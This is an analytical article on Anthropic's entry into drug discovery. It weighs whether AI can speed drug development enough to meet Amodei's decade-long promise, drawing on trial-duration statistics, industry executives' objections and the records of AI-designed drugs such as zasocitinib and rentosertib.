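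Results also varied widely by target. Of the 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound, while none of the 90 for a bacterial protein called MBP did. The prediction scores gave little indication that the MBP designs would fail. Nobody has determined the structure of any design attached to its target, so the exact binding sites are still predictions.

Even a very good binder is far from a drug. The experiment didn't test whether these proteins are safe, last long enough in the body or help with any disease. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard kind of drug, and that even for the standard kinds, tight binding is only the first step.

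### What Anthropic has not disclosed

In September, Reuters reported that it was unclear which diseases Anthropic was working on. The company has since named the two muscular dystrophies. Tranbarger plans to start several more programmes, but reports of the October announcement don't specify the diseases. There is no formal drug candidate yet, but Mithril's team hopes to choose one from existing research molecules.

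The bigger gap comes after the animal tests. R&D World noted that in June Kauderer-Abrams did not say what Anthropic would do with a promising candidate. In September he said the company was not running clinical trials "for now". A month later Anthropic said a candidate might be ready for trials in late 2028. Someone would then have to pay for the trial, find enough patients with a very rare disease and manufacture the antibody to the standard required for human use, but the reports don't name anyone who will do this.

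龙 writes in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Anthropic also plans to extend Claude's role into the human-trial stage. This could mean either that Anthropic will run trials itself or that Claude will do more of the planning work it already does for Bristol Myers Squibb.

### Selling tools to drugmakers

Anthropic's customers include Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that the company may become a competitive threat to drugmakers like these. Two people familiar with Anthropic's work told Reuters that customers may worry about the company learning from their drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, sits on Anthropic's board, which may worry rival drugmakers.

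Kauderer-Abrams answers that Anthropic isn't competing with companies whose business is bringing drugs to market. It works on diseases they neglect and stops before clinical trials. This boundary is sensible while the programmes are small, but methods carry over between diseases. If Anthropic becomes very good at designing bispecific antibodies for a rare dystrophy, the same skill would be valuable in cancer.

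Anthropic is doing both to find out where drug development gets stuck. It argues that delays occur throughout the process, not only in the design of molecules, and that the best way to find them is to get deeply involved in real drug programmes. Mithril's experience supports this, because a test of scientific knowledge would probably not have revealed that Claude orders too little material per tube.

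However, the six partnerships already give Anthropic much of that experience, so the argument for having its own programmes is weaker than the argument for working closely with drugmakers. Its own programmes do give it more control, because it can try riskier uses of Claude and publish the mistakes, which a partner might not allow. R&D World was more cynical in June, saying that Anthropic was not really a drug developer and wanted to look like one to the customers it was selling to. That view is harder to defend now that Anthropic has bought Mithril and has an antibody programme with mouse data.

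If the antibody keeps working, Anthropic could license it to a drugmaker and remain mainly a supplier of tools. If Anthropic ran the trial itself, it would go beyond the limit that Kauderer-Abrams set in September.

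## Could AI make new drugs fast enough to meet the promise?

With a lot of help from AI, a drug project begun in November 2026 could deliver an approved medicine by about 2034, if its candidate drug worked. Most of that time would be spent testing the drug in people, where AI can help least. But to meet Amodei's promise to investors, many such projects would have to succeed, enough to make cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" by late 2036, and doctors would need time to treat the patients.

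### The stages and how long they take

ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) describes how developers choose a drug target. They first hypothesize that changing the target's activity will affect a disease, then search large sets of genetic and protein data for the key molecules involved, and then try to validate their choice.

The search for a target and a molecule has no standard length. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a rough estimate based on nine companies that won approval for a biologic, a drug produced by living cells, such as an antibody. The companies took a median of 5.1 years to get from their first financing to their first trial, including any animal tests, and a quarter of them took about nine years or more.

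The later stages are better documented. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) combines data from 2000 to 2018, including records from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Stages often overlap, so the times below run from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Average time until the next stage | Share of drugs that go on |
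|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 months | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 trials | 16.6 months | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 trials | 27.2 months | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 trials | 25.9 months | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 months | 88.3% |
| Whole process | 117.1 months (9.8 years) | 8.5% |

About 7.2 of the 9.8 years come after the first trial begins. Multiplying the five success rates gives the overall rate of 8.5%, measured from the start of laboratory and animal tests. For drugs that reach phase 1, the same figures give 12.5%.

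A phase 1 trial mainly checks safety and dose, and has 51 participants on average. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Nearly two thirds of the drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, often because the original idea about the target was wrong. Phase 3 trials have about 630 patients each, and a developer typically runs three of them to show that the benefit is real.

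Amodei picked some of the hardest diseases. Of the 13 areas of medicine in the study, cancer has the lowest overall success rate, at 4.1%. The central nervous system, which would normally include both Alzheimer's and mental illness, is next at 6.7%, followed by heart and circulatory disease at 7.1%. Cancer drugs take 11 years and nervous-system drugs take 10.6, both longer than average.

More recent success rates are no better. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts a drug's chance of approval on entering phase 1 at 6.7%, based on trials from 2014 to 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Citeline counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat, which probably explains part of the difference from 12.5%. According to *Six decades of evidence*, between 80% and 91% of drugs have failed in trials since the 1960s, and about 77% of the reported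 failures had biological causes.

### What AI can shorten at each stage

AI can help most before the trials begin. For example, a gene-therapy team at the German company Bayer used AI to search 100 million patient records within days and find the five diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology, Mint reports. But AI may still pick the wrong drug target quickly. Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board, said in June that AI had largely not solved the problem of telling whether a target is right, according to MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO*.

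AI could realistically save the most time in the search for a molecule. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, told Bloomberg that he wanted to cut this step to months within a couple of years (*DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, 2025). Claude's protein-design runs took a day or two each, which makes that goal plausible for the first part of the work. But chemists still have to make the molecules and improve them. Diogo Rau, Eli Lilly's chief information and digital officer, told Fierce Biotech that the expectation of new medicines in three months is "particularly damaging" (*Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*).

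Software can predict which molecules will be toxic or unstable, so researchers test fewer bad ones in the laboratory and in animals. But animals still take time to grow and to show side effects. Alex Devereson, who works on AI in drug development at the consultancy McKinsey, told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that about a quarter of mid-stage and late-stage failures come from safety problems caused by a drug's unintended effects in the body. Current AI models do not predict these effects well. Better predictions would be very valuable, but they would do more to raise the success rate than to shorten the tests.

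A trial's length depends on how long it takes to plan it, recruit patients, follow them and analyse the results. AI can speed up the planning and analysis considerably. Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* describes how the company uses AI to summarise earlier studies, draft trial plans and simulate how changes to a plan would affect the running of a trial. Recruitment is harder to speed up but could save more time. In *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, the IQVIA Institute, a research group that belongs to a company running trials for drugmakers, called it the largest opportunity to shorten trials. AstraZeneca has hired the software company Oracle to help with recruitment. Software cannot shorten the follow-up if a trial measures whether patients are alive after three years.

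AI can also draft the thousands of pages a developer sends to the regulator and help reviewers check them. The FDA already aims to review priority drugs in six months instead of ten, so even an instant review would save less than a year on those drugs.

These gains have not yet made the industry faster. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials became longer in 2025 and the gaps between them grew by three months. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found higher phase 1 success for AI-assisted drugs at small companies, but no effect of AI on the industry's overall speed. These findings are weak evidence about the next decade, because most drugs that finished trials in 2025 had started long before today's models existed. The wider gaps between trials are more worrying, because planning the next trial is office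 work that AI should speed up.

### The figure of 14 years

After the roadshow video came out, a claim circulated that drugs take 14 years to get from their first human test to approval. The figure came from an X user who had looked at the 20 most recently approved drugs, and Kalinic repeated it. The original post, which appears in Marcus (2026), *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, gives 14 years as the mean and 10 as the median. The median is a better guide to a typical drug, because a few drugs that took decades can raise the mean of a sample of 20 a lot.

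Development times are shorter in larger samples. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time between applying to begin human testing and receiving approval was 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes to speed up development, and 8.3 years for the rest. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a longer median of 10 years for 2025.

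A typical drug therefore takes roughly 7 to 10 years. At that pace, a drug entering trials in early 2027 would win approval between 2034 and 2037, but if it took 14 years, approval would come only in 2041. Critics who use the 14-year figure make Amodei's deadline look even less realistic than it is.

### Why instant discovery would not be enough

The effect of AI on the whole timetable depends on which stages it speeds up. If each stage takes time t and AI makes it s times as fast, the total is

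T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

When one stage of a process becomes very fast, it adds almost nothing to the total time, but the other stages take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

Suppose finding a target and a molecule takes three years, and the other stages take the average times that Sertkaya and colleagues found. The whole project then takes 12.8 years.

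| What AI speeds up | Years from start to approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 9.8 |
| Trials become twice as fast, nothing else changes | 9.9 |
| Everything except trials becomes ten times as fast | 6.5 |
| Everything except trials becomes ten times as fast, and trials become twice as fast | 3.6 |

Doubling the speed of trials would save about as much time as making discovery instant. If AI improved everything except the trials, they would still take 5.8 years.

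The table's figures make Amodei's deadline look more achievable than many of his critics suggest. A project that took 6.5 years would finish in the middle of 2033, well before the deadline. But that assumes the first candidate works, and most candidates don't. If the first candidate failed in phase 3, a team that started again at the same speed would not finish until around 2039.

### Narasimhan's estimate

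Narasimhan has inside experience of drug development, but as a director of Anthropic he also has a reason to be optimistic. At the launch of Claude Science in June, he divided the delays in making a drug into three kinds. Informational delay is the time scientists spend finding out what is already known. Operational delay comes from organising trials and experiments and getting a large company to do the work. Biological delay is the wait for an experiment in cells, animals or people to give a result.

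He said AI could bring the informational delay close to zero and reduce the operational delay significantly, but "we're stuck with" the biological latency, which he put at about 60% of the total. He thought AI could cut the time to approval from roughly 12 years to seven or eight.

The estimate is already quite favourable to AI. Sixty per cent of 12 years is 7.2 years, so the other two delays take up 4.8. To finish in eight years, AI would have to remove four of those 4.8 years, or 83% of the time not spent waiting for biology. Finishing in seven years would also require shortening the biological part slightly. Bristol Myers Squibb, which already uses Claude widely, has a more modest internal target of cutting development times by 30%. Its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said at the same event that the company was on course to beat it.

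At the old pace of 12 years, a project begun in November 2026 would finish in November 2038, two years too late. At Narasimhan's faster pace, it would finish between November 2033 and November 2034. These dates assume that AI provides its full benefit from the first day. They may also leave out discovery, since The Decoder counts the 12 years from a finished drug candidate. A team that hasn't yet chosen a target would need more time.

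Narasimhan also thought AI could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, which would halve the average number of candidates needed for each approval from 12.5 to 6.25. Better safety predictions and better-designed molecules would account for much of the gain. He was less sure how much a better choice of patients would add.

If each candidate has an independent 16% chance of approval, a developer would need an average of 6.25 candidates per approved drug, but 14 to be 90% sure of at least one approval, compared with 28 at the old rate. The developer would need even more if several candidates aimed at the same mistaken target, because they would fail together. Developers can test many candidates at once, so a low success rate need not delay the first approval if they have the money and enough suitable patients.

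Doubling the success rate would be a huge achievement for medicine. Drug companies launched 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on drugs already in late-stage trials. New projects that use AI from the start can therefore do little to change what reaches patients before about 2031, leaving only the second half of Amodei's decade.

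### The objections of Ricks and Yancopoulos

Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly doubts Amodei's timetable partly because so much of biology is unmapped. His other reason, he wrote on X, is that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that randomised trials set the pace for everything else. These trials assign patients by chance to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so any difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Ricks is excited about AI but expects "steady and incremental" progress.

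Ricks had explained the first reason more fully in March. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thought general AI models were "not particularly good" at chemistry and biology because they are trained on human language. He estimated that predicting a protein's structure made up perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, and expected more progress from specialised models that each learn one narrow task.

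That objection has since weakened. In Anthropic's protein-design experiment, Claude ran the kind of specialised models Ricks favours well enough to beat typical results, so a general model can be useful without containing all the chemistry itself. Ricks is still right that much of human biology is unknown, and an AI model can't look up facts that nobody has measured.

The argument that drugs must be proven in people is harder to answer. Even if Claude produced a perfect drug for heart disease tomorrow, it would at first look the same as all the promising drugs that later failed, so regulators and doctors would still need evidence from patients.

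George Yancopoulos, the chief scientific officer of the American drug company Regeneron, accepts that AI can help in the laboratory. But he told The Wall Street Journal that it would not "miraculously come in" and cut development from 15 years to five. This fits Narasimhan's estimate that biology alone accounts for 7.2 years. Both executives therefore disagree with Amodei, who thinks that the trials themselves can become much shorter.

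Some people who doubt the timeline are still enthusiastic about AI in medicine. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that he was very optimistic about what AI would do for health, but that curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing cancer drugs, thought a realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as many now do with HIV. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, collected both remarks and plainly chose them to support his case.

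### Amodei's reply

Amodei had already answered much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, approval is much easier and faster. He thought such drugs could go from start to finish in about a year, which would be fast enough to transform medicine in 5 to 10 years if many drugs were tested at once and each needed only a few attempts.

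Statistics support his claim about trial size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive, a simple trial with two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a drug four times as effective needs 25.

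A trial of 50 people can recruit much faster than a trial of 800, but it would be much worse at finding rare side effects. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 25 people would almost certainly miss the problem. Regulators might accept that risk for a deadly cancer, but probably not for a pill that millions of healthy people would take to prevent heart disease. Researchers also still have to wait for the result after the last patient has joined.

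Amodei repeated the claim in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speculating that better drugs would shorten trials to one year. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. She co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project and wants faster trials, so she has no obvious reason to defend the present system.

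Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and drugs' effects in these rats predict their effects in people so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet a phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and follows them for three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough of them to break a bone. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

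The example shows that confidence in a drug doesn't make its trial quick. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's argument about very effective drugs, because researchers could show the benefit of a treatment that prevented nearly every fracture with far fewer participants. But they would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

FDA records give a rough idea of how much faster the best drugs move through human testing. Accelerated approval, which Amodei mentions, lets a company rely on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. Wong and colleagues found that these drugs took a median of 4.9 years from the start of human testing to the application for approval, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme. The difference is substantial, but the two groups include different diseases and the programme may not account for all of it. Even with accelerated approval,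 three quarters of the drugs took at least four years.

*Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, reports a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application for approval. A few drugs go much faster, such as the cancer drug adagrasib, which took 2.9 years. Anthropic hopes to have its own muscular dystrophy programme ready for trials in late 2028. The company could apply for approval in 2031 at adagrasib's pace, but at the median pace it would apply in early 2036 and might get an answer around the end of that year or in 2037.

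### Covid-19 vaccines and Alzheimer's disease

Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence for Amodei's view. They took an average of seven months from the first trials to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of 9 years and 4 months for vaccines approved in the previous five years, according to FDAnews (2021). Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months and argues that two should have been enough.

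The vaccines worked extremely well, as his argument requires, but their main trials still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers. The trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and infected people fell ill within days, so a clear difference between the groups appeared in a few months. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Other drugs could benefit from the same urgency and money, but much of the speed came from the disease itself, and most of the illnesses on Amodei's list progress slowly.

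Alzheimer's disease is close to the opposite case. Patients decline over years, and the rate varies a lot between people. Even if a drug stopped the decline completely from the first dose, after six months the treated patients would be better off only by the amount the untreated patients had lost. If the decline is steady, this is a third of the difference after 18 months. By the formula above, the six-month trial would therefore need about nine times as many patients as the 18-month one.

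A drug that restored lost memory would show its value sooner. But Amodei forecast that Alzheimer's would be prevented, which takes even longer to prove because researchers have to treat people who are still well and see who develops dementia years later. He accepts that his lifespan forecast has a similar problem. Scientists might double lifespan within 5 to 10 years, he says, without yet knowing it, because the studies would not have run long enough.

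The most promising way to shorten these trials is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood test or scan that reliably predicts how patients will do later. If a change in the blood after six months predicted dementia ten years later, researchers could finish a prevention trial quickly. AI could help find such a marker by comparing data from many old trials, but researchers would still have to show that it predicts dementia, and regulators would have to accept it. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, and blames its length more on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process than on the science. If an Alzheimer's marker took as long, it would arrive after Amodei's deadline.

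### What regulators have proposed

Regulators have been trying to speed up drug development. In the United States, the Trump administration is pushing for less animal testing, and Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that this will probably shift more work to computer models and 3D human tissue. This could shorten the stage before trials, if those methods predict harm at least as well as animals do. Roland reports that by May 2026 the FDA had also released draft guidance on how companies may use AI in the evidence they submit. Japan's drug regulator has created the post of chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

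These measures mostly affect paperwork, analysis and laboratory tests. As Mint points out, new rules on AI in submissions and trial data don't help researchers find the right patients or monitor them during a study.

Teslo proposes that the US adopt a system like Australia's, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. American companies also need to apply to the FDA first. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. The change would give AI developers human data sooner, and they need that data to make better predictions. It would save months at the start of phase 1 but would not shorten the years of follow-up in phase 3.

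## Can AI find drugs that work?

AI has helped chemists design at least one drug that clearly works. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, beat a placebo and two rival pills in large trials, and US regulators are due to decide on it in early 2027. But its target was already known from other drugs in development. There is much less evidence that AI can find new target proteins, and many of the drug industry's doubts are about whether it can.

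### Why a drug that binds its target can fail

According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a good target must help cause the disease, and a drug must be able to act on it. A binding test, like the one Anthropic's partners ran on Claude's minibinders, checks only part of the second condition.

A drug's target may turn out not to drive the disease. A protein can be plentiful in sick tissue because the disease raised its level, in which case blocking it doesn't help the patient. Failure rates are highest for drugs that target a protein no earlier drug has targeted, and for diseases whose causes scientists understand poorly, such as Alzheimer's.

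A drug can also cause harm elsewhere in the body. It may bind to other proteins that resemble the target, or the target itself may have a useful function in the liver or heart.

Some drugs work in only some patients, and the developer can't tell which patients those are. Suppose a quarter of patients respond strongly, with an effect size (d) of 0.8, and the rest don't respond at all, so the average effect is 0.2. A trial needs about 16/d² patients per group, which is 25 if it recruits only responders but 400 if it recruits everybody. With 100 per group, a trial that recruited everybody would miss the benefit about 70% of the time, and the developer might abandon a drug that could have helped a quarter of patients a lot.

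Nobody has good figures for all of these causes. A failed trial shows that the patients did no better, but often doesn't show whether the target, the dose or the choice of patients was wrong. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*, a 2026 review, attributes 40% to 50% of clinical failures to a lack of efficacy, which covers both wrong targets and failures to identify the patients who would respond. McKinsey's Alex Devereson estimates that unintended effects in the body account for about a quarter of mid-stage and late-stage failures.

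Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira Therapeutics, gave a much higher figure for the patient problem. SynBioBeta reports him saying that in two thirds of clinical failures, the target and the drug work but developers can't find the patients who respond. That is more than the review's whole share for lack of efficacy, so he must be counting differently. His figure is also very hard to check, because proving it would mean finding those patients. Xaira is building models to find them, which gives him a reason to think there are many.

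The broader figure of 77% for biological causes also needs care. It comes from *Need for NAMs*, which combined 36 datasets on failures between 1963 and 2016. The same researchers explain in *Six decades of evidence* that they counted the reasons developers reported and did not try to find the ultimate cause of each failure.

*Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials by the reason they ended. Too few patients had joined in 37% of them. Researchers stopped 7.6% because of negative results and 3.4% because of safety or side effects. A stopped trial doesn't always mean the drug failed, and these figures leave out trials that ran to their planned end and found no benefit.

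### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

No drug generally regarded as AI-designed had won approval by November 2026. Mint reports that only a few companies built around AI have reached late-stage trials, and that the FDA has not approved any of their drugs.

One possible exception is a cancer vaccine from Merck and Moderna that is different for each patient. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* says the FDA recently approved it. Oliver Vince, co-founder of Basecamp Research, argues that the trial really tested the algorithm that designs each dose. But in the same article, Garry Pairaudeau, a veteran of AstraZeneca and the AI drug company Exscientia, says no AI-designed drug is on the market. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist quoted by Scientific Computing World, says it is debatable what counts as discovered by AI.

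Three drugs show how differently companies have used the technology.

| Drug | Disease | Target | What AI helped with | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | TYK2, already known | The molecule | Under FDA review |
| Golukibart, or GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | TSLP, already known | The antibody | Two phase 3 trials under way |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | TNIK, new for this disease | The target and the molecule | Phase 3 trial under way |

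Zasocitinib has by far the best results. Takeda compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two main phase 3 trials. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 16.8% and 15.9% on apremilast and 5% and 4% on placebo. Skin cleared completely in 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on zasocitinib and about 1% of those on placebo.

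Takeda then tested zasocitinib against Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which also acts on TYK2. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda says its application to the FDA is based on results from nearly 3,000 patients.

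Those are excellent results, but it is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Zasocitinib came from Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company that sold it to Takeda for $4 billion. *Evolving Drug Discovery*, by Nimbus's chief executive (Kazimi, 2026), describes years of work that moved from computational chemistry and physics-based design to machine learning and, more recently, coding agents. The drug is strong evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target, but it is little evidence about general models such as Claude, which Nimbus adopted later.

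Golukibart also has a known target, TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. Doctors already prescribe an antibody against it, tezepelumab, which patients take every four weeks. Generate Biomedicines used AI to engineer golukibart, an antibody that should need only two injections a year.

Generate Biomedicines' two phase 3 trials have the same design. Both test 300 mg of the drug every 26 weeks in adults and adolescents with severe uncontrolled asthma. Generate Biomedicines (2026) reports that the main measure is how many asthma attacks patients have over 52 weeks. By August, regulators in 33 of a planned 42 countries had approved the trials, and the company was recruiting patients on several continents.

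Only early results are available so far. In phase 1, a single dose lowered signs of inflammation for at least six months, and half of the antibody was still in the body after about 98 days. BioSpace's *Generate Bio drops as data accidentally leaked ahead of European conference* describes similar results in 40 patients with another lung disease, COPD. Five of them had serious adverse events, none of which Generate attributed to the drug. The antibody seems to last as long as its designers intended, but the phase 3 trials have yet to show that it prevents attacks.

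Rentosertib is the most interesting of the three, because Insilico used AI to choose both the molecule and its target, TNIK. Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The three approved drugs only slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

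In the earlier phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

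Both averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Together these imply a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from just below zero to roughly 245 ml. Chance could explain the benefit, especially since this was the best of three doses. But the effect tended to rise with the dose, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

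The safety results are a bigger worry. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest single dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, although the investigators said treatment-related events were rare and similar across groups. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of the 18 finished the course. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the approved drugs.

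The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of 320 patients over 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly loss of forced vital capacity, and all 47 centres are in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial therefore won't resolve one criticism the researchers made of their phase 2a study, that all participants lived in China and were of similar race.

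The first patient received rentosertib in September. Xu told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all went well. Success would be the best evidence yet that AI can find a new drug target that matters in patients.

Several other AI-designed drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug BEN-2293 was an early failure, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports limited efficacy for Recursion's REC-994. Exscientia gave up its cancer drug EXS-21546 after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind had little effect. Better chemistry would not have helped that programme if the target was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181 looked safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. Companies sometimes abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so not every discontinued drug is a scientific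 failure.

### How AI-designed drugs fare in each phase

The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 compounds that AI companies had taken into trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the analysis found that 21 of 24 compounds (87.5%) succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2.

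Sertkaya and colleagues found that 60.2% of drugs in general get through phase 1 and 35.9% get through phase 2. AI-designed drugs therefore seem to do much better in the first phase and about the same in the second. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests this is because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. AI has become good at making molecules with good drug properties, but it hasn't yet been shown to choose better targets.

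Four successes out of ten is too small a sample to rely on, though. The true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-designed drugs could be far worse than ordinary ones or twice as good. The phase 1 result is firmer, with a plausible range of 68% to 97%, all above the general rate.

Sources also disagree about the industry success rate used for comparison. ProMarket, which attributes the analysis to Boston Consulting Group, treats 40% as the ordinary rate for phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an industry average of 29% from the research firm PitchBook. The four successes are therefore an improvement on PitchBook's figure but no change from ProMarket's.

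Newer figures show a similar pattern. Roland reports that 75% of AI-assisted drugs at small companies got through phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. In phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. This is mildly good news, because if AI had only been getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2. Too few AI-assisted drugs have finished phase 3 to judge how well they do there.

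The selection of drugs probably inflates the phase 1 figures. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programmes deal with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland likewise found that the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. The 2024 analysis also included existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and researchers often already know a lot about the safety of such drugs.

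If the phase 1 advantage is real, it would raise the overall success rate only modestly. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, 12.5% of drugs entering trials win approval. Raising phase 1 success to 75% and leaving the other stages unchanged would increase that to 15.6%, and raising it to 87.5% would increase it to 18.2%. To double the original rate with phase 1 success at 75%, developers would also need to raise phase 2 success from 36% to about 58%, which would require them to get much better at choosing targets and patients.

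### Vertex and the 50 AI companies

Jeff Leiden of Vertex told The Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint republished, that Vertex had used roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 drug compounds. None of them produced a working drug. "It just doesn't work by itself," he said.

Vertex's result with the 50 companies is closer to one large test than to 50 separate ones, because they all worked on the same data. If the collection contained no good starting point for the diseases Vertex cared about, all 50 would have failed however good their software was.

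The failure Leiden described is much more damaging if by a working drug he meant a molecule that worked in cells or animals than if he meant an approved medicine. Few of the companies would have had time to get a medicine approved, since trials alone usually take years.

Leiden gave no dates or methods, so some of the attempts may predate the current models. Tessier-Lavigne told SynBioBeta's conference that until 2023 AI in drug discovery mostly meant adjusting existing molecules. That year, David Baker's laboratory showed that AI could design entirely new proteins with a high success rate. This is a good reason not to apply Leiden's experience to protein drugs in 2026. It is a weaker reason to discount that experience if Vertex's compounds were conventional small molecules, because progress with proteins doesn't necessarily extend to them.

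Leiden's narrower claim, that AI doesn't find drugs by itself, is hard to dispute. Tessier-Lavigne doesn't expect to get a finished drug candidate by pushing a button any time soon. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams told pharmaphorum that people still provide the judgement in drug discovery, but he expects a few talented people with many AI agents to run ten or twenty programmes within a few years. Leiden's experience is a reason to doubt that forecast, though Mithril's one employee did get an antibody as far as testing in mice with Claude's help.

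### Easy problems and hard ones

Devereson accepts that AI has sped up the design of experimental medicines, but says they may still not work as drugs. He told The Wall Street Journal that investors favour the easiest problems over the most important ones. According to McKinsey, venture capital and private equity firms put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about twice as much as in 2023.

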